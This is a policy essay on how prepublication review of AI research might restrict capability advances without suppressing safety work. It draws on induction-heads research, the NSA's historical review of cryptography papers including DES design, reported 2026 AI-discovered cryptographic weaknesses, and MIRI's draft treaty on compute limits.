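# Designing review criteria that restrict AI capability advances without suppressing safety research

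## What a reviewer of AI papers would have to decide

In prepublication review, someone examines a paper before it appears and has a say over whether, when or in what form it is published. Some people who worry about the pace of AI development want AI research reviewed this way to hold back capability advances, which are findings that let developers build AI systems that can do more, or build equally able ones more cheaply. Most of them also want safety research, which aims to reduce harm from AI systems, to continue. These aims can conflict because safety researchers study the same systems as other AI researchers, and what they learn about how a system works may help someone build a better one.

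Safety research here mainly means alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network computes its outputs, and evaluation researchers measure what AI systems can do and how they behave.

### An invented paper

Suppose an interpretability team studies how a language model learns from examples in its prompt. A user types a few English words, each followed by its equivalent in a made-up language, then repeats one of the English words, and the model gives the correct translation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, in-context learning, as picking up new associations from the input alone, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

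The team finds that the model learns from examples in its prompt using parts of the network that search back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. When the team switches those parts off, the model stops learning from examples. The team hopes auditors will use the result to check whether text planted in a prompt is changing a model's behaviour. But near the end of the paper, the team also points out that the computation today's models use for this search grows with the square of the text's length, and that a design built around searching and copying could probably use much less. The team has not built such a design. What should a reviewer do with this "prompt-learning paper"?

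Something similar has happened. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that components called induction heads may be the main mechanism of in-context learning in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In the sequence A B C A B, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an induction head attends to the C because C followed B last time. It depends on heads in earlier layers to locate that position.

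Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, then used toy tasks from that line of work to design an architecture that needs less compute. They tested state space models, whose compute grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text. On the simpler task, two existing designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent, while attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier text, scored 100. Fu and colleagues built a new layer, H3, to add the abilities the older designs lacked, and it also scored 100. A hybrid with only two attention layers predicted web text better than a transformer of similar size (a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6, where lower is better), and the hybrid models could generate text 2.4 times faster than transformers.

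A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake with the prompt-learning paper. If the reviewer holds it and the cheaper design would never have worked beyond small models, it is a wrongly held paper, or false positive, meaning a restricted paper whose publication would not have advanced capabilities enough to matter. If the reviewer clears it and a developer uses the design to train next year's models at half the cost, it is a missed paper, or false negative, meaning a cleared paper that does advance capabilities enough to matter. Missed papers tend to be discovered because somebody builds what they describe, but a wrongly held paper may never be, because the people who could have shown that the design was useless never read about it.

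### Four kinds of review criterion

A reviewer uses a criterion to decide whether to allow a paper's release. The criterion can be based on the paper's topic, its authors' purpose, its predicted effect or its measured effect. The table applies each kind of criterion to the prompt-learning paper and, for comparison, to the H3 paper.

| Criterion | What the reviewer looks at | Prompt-learning paper | Fu and colleagues |
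|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of the paper | Clear, if it counts as interpretability | Hold |
| Purpose | Why the authors did the work | Clear | Hold |
| Predicted effect | What readers will probably do with it | Hold, if the cheaper design looks workable | Hold |
| Measured effect | Test scores with and without the method | Clear | Hold |

A reviewer would hold the H3 paper under any of the four criteria, so easy cases like it don't help in choosing between them. For the prompt-learning paper, the decision would depend on which criterion the reviewer used.

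A criterion by topic is a list of subjects, so the reviewer needs to know what the paper is about but doesn't need to predict its consequences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), lists the design of more efficient AI chips as restricted research. If the list leaves out interpretability, the prompt-learning paper passes. If it includes language-model architectures, the reviewer has grounds to hold the paper because one paragraph near the end describes a more efficient design. Deleting that paragraph could change the outcome, even though a competent reader might work out the design without it.

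Under a criterion by purpose, the reviewer clears the paper because the team set out to help auditors. The reviewer would hold the same paper if it came from a group looking for more efficient architectures. That difference is hard to defend if the worry is about what readers will do. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, also give a reason not to rely on good intentions. Researchers often present modelling user preferences as a safety goal, but it can amount to making models more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Gains in general capability that result from safety research are capability side effects, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call capabilities externalities.

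If the criterion is a paper's predicted effect, the reviewer estimates what will follow from publication, and the prompt-learning paper begins to seem like one to hold back. The strength of that case depends on how much computation the method saves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of progress. On the same trend, a design that halved the computation would be equivalent to between seven and eight months of progress.

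But the reviewer has no such figure for an architecture that nobody has built. Even the mechanism may be less well established than it looks. For induction heads, the 2022 paper had strong evidence in small attention-only models but mainly correlations in large ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists prepublication review among 28 possible ways to verify a ban on some AI research, and in the same list calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult".

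A criterion based on measured effect replaces the forecast with an experiment. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how their method affects both a safety metric and proxies for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The prompt-learning team's method inspects a model without changing its scores, so the measured effect is zero and the reviewer clears the paper. To get any other result, the reviewer would have to have the cheaper architecture built and trained, which is the kind of capability research the review is meant to slow down.

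### The decision as a comparison

Whichever kind of evidence the reviewer uses, there remains the question of how large a capability advance has to be before holding the paper is worth it. One defensible answer is a comparison: hold a paper only if the expected harm from faster capability progress exceeds the expected loss to safety work. Written out, the reviewer holds the paper if

*p* × *t* × *h* > *L*

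where *p* is the probability that publication leads to a capability advance that would not have come anyway, *t* is the time by which that advance brings later systems forward, *h* is the harm for each month brought forward, and *L* is what safety work can expect to lose if the paper stays unpublished.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to count faster AI progress as a harm. Safety researchers use current AI systems in their work. If progress runs twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of systems before developers replace it, so they have done less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If this is the main harm, a reviewer can measure both the harm a paper does by speeding up progress and its benefit to safety in months of work by the safety field.

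As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a reviewer of the prompt-learning paper gives the cheaper design a 30 percent chance of working and thinks it would bring later systems forward by six months. Publication would then bring them forward by an expected 1.8 months. Interpretability teams make up a fifth of the field, and doing without the paper would set them back five months, an average of one month across the field. Because 1.8 months is more than one, the reviewer holds the paper. But this decision depends on a guess about an untested architecture. If the reviewer puts its chance of working at 10 percent instead, the expected acceleration drops to 0.6 months and the reviewer should clear the paper.

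The comparison above also leaves out some reasons to publish. Scher and colleagues concede that halting capability research means forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, which a reviewer who cares about them would count in favour of publishing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, write that reduced openness can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and nations. They also note that people are often sceptical of restriction because they think another group will probably develop and release the same thing. That possibility lowers *p*. If three other teams are about to publish the same mechanism, holding this paper back achieves very little, however useful the mechanism is to developers.

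A reviewer has options between full publication and none. Whittlestone and Ovadya break release down into content, timing and distribution. For the prompt-learning paper, the reviewer could ask the authors to cut the paragraph on architecture or to wait six months, or could limit the paper to a named list of interpretability groups (closed sharing). Cutting the paragraph would probably do the least to restrict capability advances, because anyone who understood the mechanism in the paper could still try what Fu and colleagues did when they designed H3 from tasks that capture what induction heads do. Closed sharing keeps more of the paper's value to safety work, provided the list includes the people who would have used it.

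### The absolute and the comparative test

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer researchers two standards. The milder, comparative standard is that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. The absolute standard, which they suggest for those who want to be more cautious, is to avoid capability side effects altogether. A reviewer could apply the first by asking whether a paper helps capabilities more than safety, and the second by asking whether it advances capabilities at all.

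The absolute test is stricter than the comparative test. A finding that helps safety and adds nothing to capabilities passes both, but one that adds a little to capabilities and a great deal to safety passes only the comparative test. The prompt-learning paper could easily report such a finding. To fail it under the absolute test, the reviewer needs only one plausible route from the finding to a cheaper model, which the paper describes. The comparative test also requires the reviewer to judge how much the finding helps auditors.

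Much ordinary safety work would be at risk of failing the absolute test, including training models on human preferences and work on truthfulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a model can become more truthful partly by becoming more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. Evaluation work would also be at risk, because a test that reveals what a model can do also helps developers choose which design to pursue. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), a small recall task associated with the induction-heads work became a popular way to assess promising architectures with few resources.

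The comparative test is more lenient toward such work but harder to apply, because a reviewer must decide how much added safety offsets a given gain in capability. In one of their examples, Hendrycks and Mazeika measure capability by an image classifier's accuracy and safety by how well it detects anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those it was trained on. Nothing determines how many points of accuracy should cancel a point of anomaly detection. They do supply a baseline, since more accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better without anyone trying. If a method improves detection only as much as its gain in accuracy would predict, the paper can report a better safety score without improving the balance between safety and capability.

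They were also writing for researchers assessing their own projects, and they warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. A researcher whose idea fails the absolute standard can pick another project, but a reviewer who rejects a paper under the same standard keeps a finished result from everyone else, including the safety researchers who would have built on it.

The choice of test also determines what counts as a mistake. The definitions of wrongly held and missed papers both depend on whether a paper advances capabilities "enough to matter". Under the absolute test, any real advance is enough, while under the comparative test, the advance must outweigh what the paper does for safety. Two reviewers applying different tests could therefore agree on every fact about the prompt-learning paper and still disagree about whether holding it was a mistake.

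At present, laboratories make most of these decisions, often for commercial reasons. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have described embargoes of up to six months on their papers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Treaty drafters such as Scher would instead give the decisions to an international authority. There is also a precedent for review by a security agency, since the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed cryptography papers before publication.

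## How the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects the secret communications of the United States. Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography was largely confined to the agency, and the market for unclassified products was small, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then university researchers began to publish on the subject. The government had not commissioned their work and could not simply classify it, and the work was useful to companies that had started sending sensitive data between computers. Over about five years, the agency and its staff tried several ways to control what was published, and the agency ended up with voluntary prepublication review.

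### From a warning letter to a study group

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium that included several important cryptography papers. According to Wallerstein's history for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Meyer warned that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. One of the talks, by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford, dealt with public-key cryptography, in which people can publish the key for encrypting messages to them and keep the key for reading those messages private. The institute held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would be legally behind them,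 and the government did nothing. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own.

The next intervention was an official order. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office wrote to Davida that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The office didn't give a reason or an end date, or say whether he could appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government rescinded the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published. He said that middle managers had made the decision and that the agency had no internal way to challenge it. In its 1980 report,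 *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, the House Committee on Government Operations refused to excuse the order as a well-meaning blunder.

Inman deliberately requested a secrecy order on a voice scrambler that a group of inventors in Seattle hoped to sell. He told the journal *Science* that he did so because his senior reviewers had disagreed about whether to classify the device. He thought that when there was uncertainty, the agency should "err on the side of national security". Under this criterion, uncertainty about whether an invention is harmful is enough reason to keep it secret, and the public's loss is given no weight. The government lifted this order too, in October 1978.

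The agency also tried to influence research grants. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already checked and found no such directive for research. They agreed to let the agency comment on grant proposals, but would not accept advice against funding a proposal unless the agency gave reasons.

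In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA public-key system. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the research itself. Adleman did not want the NSA's money, and he asked what would happen if the agency tried to classify his work and he refused. The foundation eventually funded both men, but it required Adleman to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

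None of these powers applied to an academic who wanted neither a patent nor a grant. Export rules might have, but *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, reports that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying them to publications was unconstitutional. In a 1979 public speech, Inman complained that the government had too little power over cryptology done outside the government. He had already indicated to *Science* that the NSA would like something like the Atomic Energy Act, under which the government can classify any American's work on nuclear weapons.

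In the same speech he set conditions for any new restriction. It should cover only a central core of critical information, the government should bear the burden of proof, a court should review each decision, and anyone who lost money should get compensation. He also wanted the criteria to be as clear as possible without revealing damaging information.

Congress passed no such law. Instead the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Davida was also a member. Because the evidence was secret, Schwartz suggested that the group provisionally accept on faith that publishing cryptography could sometimes endanger national security.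 The members voted seven to one to consider restraints on publication, while reserving judgment on whether restraints were desirable. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed that meeting, later complained that few of the members knew any cryptology.

### What the study group proposed

The group first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it. The members rejected this partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They had neither sought nor received security clearances. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary arrangement, and the one they recommended for a trial worked like this:

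1. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA decides which areas of research to cover.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wants, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them appointed by the director of the NSA and three by the President's science adviser.
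5. The author and the journal then do as they like. Neither has to take part in the first place, and neither has to comply.

The NSA used a list of topics to decide which authors to invite, then judged each manuscript by its predicted effect. It could ask for a cut or a delay instead of suppression, so the scheme allowed the partial forms of release that Whittlestone and Ovadya describe for AI. People from outside the agency held a majority on the appeal committee. Under a draft from September 1980, the committee's members would have held security clearances and advised the director on whether the government should try to stop publication. Under the final version, an author could ignore the agency, the committee or both.

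Authors could not count on an explanation. At a congressional hearing in 1980, Inman described a related difficulty with research funding. When an academic proposes work that the government has already done in secret, officials struggle to explain why they need not pay for it again. Manuscript reviewers would face the same problem whenever they knew more than the author. Asking an author to delete a paragraph reveals that it matters, and fully explaining why may reveal more than the paragraph would have.

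### Why the agency worried about both ciphers and attacks

Cryptography has two halves, cipher design (making encryption methods) and cryptanalysis (finding ways to break them). Work in either could be dangerous to publish, so an NSA reviewer could not simply hold papers on one and clear papers on the other.

The NSA had reasons to fear the publication of both new ciphers and attacks on existing ones. If an American professor published a strong new cipher, a foreign government could adopt it, and the NSA might no longer be able to read that government's messages. The cipher might also resemble one the United States was using, which would help a foreign power attack the American one. If an attack was published, a foreign ministry that read about a weakness in its own system would replace the system, and an attack on a commercial cipher might also work on an American military one. Inman said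 in 1979 that the agency would not be in the business of intercepting signals if it did not at least occasionally break a code. He feared that academics would duplicate some of those successes and that the targets would then improve their codes.

Cipher machines also stay in service for a long time. Wallerstein reports that some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was then working on codes and equipment meant to last through 2030. Theoretical work on newer designs could therefore shorten the useful life of machines already in the field and end the practice of keeping old ones going with small modifications.

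Civilians also needed research on both designing and breaking ciphers. A bank wants a strong cipher, and it has little reason to trust one that nobody outside the designer's office has tried to break. Wallerstein sets out the government's case at length, but concedes that too much secrecy in cryptological research could itself damage national security. American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, and foreign agents might try to cause economic chaos by tampering with their data. Strong commercial encryption would defend against that.

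The same paper could help or harm security, depending on who read it. Suppose a mathematician finds a flaw in a cipher used by American banks and by an unfriendly government. If the flaw is published, both will switch to another cipher, which protects the banks but deprives the NSA of a source of intelligence. An NSA reviewer has to weigh the benefit to the banks against the loss to the reviewer's own agency.

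### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the traffic of its cash machines. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorises a machine to pay out and send it repeatedly. IBM built a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The full algorithm was public, but the reasons behind its design were kept secret until one of its designers explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

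DES encrypts a 64-bit block under a secret 56-bit key. It splits the block in half and works on the halves for sixteen rounds. Each round mixes one half with part of the key and feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The mixing uses exclusive-or (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

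An attacker who tries to follow one message through the sixteen rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. The IBM team knew a way round this by 1974. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker takes two messages and follows the difference between them. If *a* and *b* are the bits about to enter an S-box and *k* is the part of the key mixed into both, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

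The key cancels out, so the attacker can tell how the two inputs differ without knowing any of the key, and can then make a good guess at how the outputs will differ. In one DES S-box, for example, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. Eight of those pairs give the output difference 0010, but only two would if all sixteen possible output differences were equally common. The attacker combines guesses like this across the rounds, has the target machine encrypt an enormous number of message pairs, and looks for a pair that comes out as predicted, which reveals some of the key.

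The designers could not prevent correct guesses, but they could make a long string of them very unlikely. One criterion allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs with any given input difference to produce the same output difference, so each guess is right at most a quarter of the time. If a string of guesses involves *n* S-boxes that behave independently, the probability that every guess is right is at most (1/4)<sup>*n*</sup>. Other criteria forced differences to spread, with the aim that any pattern would involve an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over twelve rounds that makes about 19, and (1/4)<sup>19</sup> is less than one in 270 billion. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack in public, they estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 160 trillion messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key.

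A cryptographer who read the criterion about the eight pairs in 1977 would have seen that its designers were worried about differences between pairs of inputs, and asking why would have led most of the way to the attack. By Coppersmith's account, IBM and the NSA discussed this and decided against disclosure, because the attack worked on many ciphers besides DES and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. The tables included the defence, so every DES user benefited from it, but the explanation stayed secret until after academics had rediscovered the attack around 1990.

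Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes and admits to strong opinions about them, so he is not a neutral source on the motives. But anybody can verify the technical part of his account by checking the published tables against the criteria, and outsiders had found several of the criteria by reverse engineering before he listed them. Biham and Shamir mention in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that, shortly before their book went to the publishers, he revealed what his team had known.

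The secrecy led many people to suspect that IBM and the NSA were hiding a trap door in the cipher, though according to Coppersmith they were hiding a strength. The suspicion had some basis, since the National Research Council notes that cutting the key from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 clearly weakened the cipher, even though some changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis. The secrecy also left designers elsewhere with no published account of the attack to test their own work against. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and a cryptanalyst broke a four-round version in 1988 using some of the same ideas. NTT moved to eight rounds, and in 1990 another cryptanalyst published an attack on that version too.

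The DES compromise would be harder to apply to most AI safety research. A bank can use an S-box without knowing why its numbers were chosen. But the auditors in the prompt-learning example need to know which parts of the network search and copy, so they would have nothing to use if a reviewer withheld the explanation.

### Forty-six papers

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the study group's procedures. It judged that two had implications for national security, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached a settlement that Wallerstein describes as satisfactory to everyone. The arrangement continued after its trial period, and in 1996 the National Research Council reported that it was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, and that there seemed to have been no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

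The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is the best evidence that a security agency can review a research field without stifling it. It is weaker evidence that the agency could tell harmful papers from harmless ones. Authors chose whether to submit, and those who expected objections had the most reason not to. Nobody outside the agency checked whether it had missed anything in the 44 papers it cleared, or whether the two it objected to would have done any harm. Wallerstein does not describe what was in those two papers or what their authors changed. Because researchers could ignore the review, it was unlikely to frighten many of them, so the absence of a chilling effect is little evidence of what a compulsory review would do.

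The agency's record outside the scheme gives some reason for doubt. It put a secrecy order on Davida's device when the material was already in print. When it reviewed its older secrecy orders, it rescinded 62 in a single year, and by 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. Some of the 62 may have been justified when the agency first requested them, but they stayed in force until it reviewed them.

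Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the scheme, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraints. He feared that a voluntary system would be a step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls. He also doubted that a reviewer could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. At the 1980 hearing he had said that computer science made this especially hard, because a microprocessor made it trivial to turn a procedure on paper into a machine that encrypts, and because several branches of mathematics bore directly on cryptography without being about it. Rivest raised a similar concern about Adleman's proposal, which dealt with what makes a computation hard or easy. He worried that if this counted as cryptography, much of basic computer science might too.

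The NSA, by contrast, thought the scheme was too weak to stop a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough that could do serious damage. Because authors sent manuscripts to the agency and the journal at the same time, copies could be circulating among referees before the agency had read them. The agency also expected the risk to grow as more researchers entered the field. At the hearing Inman had testified that none of the ideas to come out of universities and companies so far was new to the government, but people inside the agency worried about how far the same researchers might get in ten years.

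A clean record over 46 papers could not have settled that worry. Suppose, for illustration, that one cryptography paper in 500 is a blockbuster. The chance that a batch of 46 contains at least one is then about 9 percent, so even a reviewer who would miss every blockbuster would have had a better than 90 percent chance of finishing the trial without missing one. If most of the harm comes from a few rare papers, as it may with AI capabilities too, a review body can work for years before anyone finds out whether it can catch them.

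### The weaknesses found in 2026

More than forty years later, AI systems produced findings of the kind the agency had feared. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by a quantum computer. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

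Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

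Information about what the NSA asked of the companies comes mainly from unnamed sources. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. They said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. According to the same two people, the agency has drafted further rules and shared them with the companies. The rules would require a US security clearance for anyone in the AI industry doing sensitive cryptographic work, make it harder for commercial users of AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be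 formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, written for Axios, VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account, also without naming sources, but is less sure that every company complied with the request to pause. In his version, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He approves of the arrangement, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

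If these accounts are right, the agency has moved well beyond the study group's scheme. In 1982, an author with a finished paper might be told the agency's reasons, could appeal to a committee with a majority from outside the agency, and could publish anyway. A pause stops research before there is a paper to review, and a clearance rule determines who may do the research. Of the reported measures, only the first look at findings closely resembles prepublication review.

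On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He did not confirm the details of the pauses. He also described encryption as something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, which limits how far his argument supports review of other AI research. The NSA has spent decades making and breaking codes but has no comparable history with neural-network architectures.

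Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, draws a different line in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, since defenders may need time, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust modern ciphers because decades of open attempts to break them have failed, and that a halt would end that testing without stopping adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in the field. Still, the joint statement cites her on this point, so the companies whose research has reportedly stopped have publicly endorsed part of her argument.

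Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also distrusts the NSA as a reviewer. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him telling Reuters that outsiders never know whether the agency's "sword" or its "shield" is in charge. The study group's scheme had the same problem because the agency that judged whether an attack should be published also used attacks.

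Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. He argues that if the agency knew and kept quiet to exploit them, it bears some responsibility for the rushed and expensive migration now beginning.

The researchers who have had to stop work have complained only through Reuters' sources. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and compared that with estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. AI companies employ many such people, and the clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions or move the research to American staff.

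As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts whom the companies or the government briefed are sworn to silence, and everybody else has been guessing. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms that the NSA singled out in its guidance that the hidden discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used kind of public-key cryptography, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use that word differently from other people. Nobody has confirmed either claim. The guidance raised the same problem as DES, because officials could hardly tell people what to protect first without hinting at what was weak.

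### An attack that Anthropic published

Anthropic has published some of its cryptanalysis. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that one of its models found while working with a single researcher. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the cryptographic equivalent of signing a document, and was meant to resist quantum computers. The web forum post *AI, Crypto, and Quantum Computers* (2026) traces its security to a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

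In both the HAWK result and the withheld findings, an AI system discovered a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic scheme, so a criterion based on topic would treat them alike. Publishing the HAWK result exposed no users because nobody had deployed the scheme, and the standards body avoided adopting a weak one. The withheld findings, from this autumn, concern cryptography that people rely on now, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems off it until the first half of 2027.

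Before a cryptanalyst's paper appears, a reviewer can find out with reasonable confidence whether anyone is using the cipher and how long they would need to replace it. The reviewer of the prompt-learning paper has no such facts to look up, because the harm would come from a design that nobody has built yet, and switching to something else would not protect anyone from it.

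## The case for rules written in advance

A reviewer has little evidence for forecasting what readers will do with an AI paper. One way to avoid the forecast is to publish a list of restricted kinds of research in advance and ask the reviewer only whether a paper falls under it. The most fully developed version of this approach comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

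MIRI's proposals are in two texts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. A November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues at MIRI reuses much of the treaty's wording but restricts less research. Below, "the draft treaty" means the text published with the book, and "the agreement", Scher and colleagues' own term, means their version.

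### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

Both texts begin with limits on computing power. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would also move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy.

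The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. The threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, which Scher and colleagues cite, is an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to lower their limits threefold each year as well. If they start at 16 H100s, the limit after *t* years is

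16 / 3<sup>*t*</sup>

which is about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On this trend the limit would therefore reach home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

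An average also hides sudden jumps, such as the 7.2-fold saving that the same study attributes to the transformer. Inspectors could adjust to steady improvement, but another jump of that size might come with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning might need so little computation that limits on chips would hardly affect them.

A sceptic could answer that limits on chips would slow algorithmic research too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The evidence that Scher collects is mixed. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and then scale poorly, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale. But Barnett (2025) found that about half of the innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and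 DeepSeek-V3, had taken less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. A research group could do that work on half the hardware that MIRI's limits would leave unmonitored.

Limits on chips would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. The threefold figure is likely too high for a world with such limits, because it comes from years without them. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on the full rate, because MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Even at a fifth of the historical pace, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in under thirteen years. Anyone who wants a halt that long has good reason to restrict research as well as hardware.

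### Why write the categories down

Researchers can consult a published list before they start work, an advantage over leaving each decision to a reviewer's judgment. The NSA saw cryptography manuscripts only when the research was finished, and George Davida had applied for a patent on his encryption device six months before he learned it was a problem. Scher and colleagues expect a clear prohibition to work mainly by deterring people who never come before a reviewer, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

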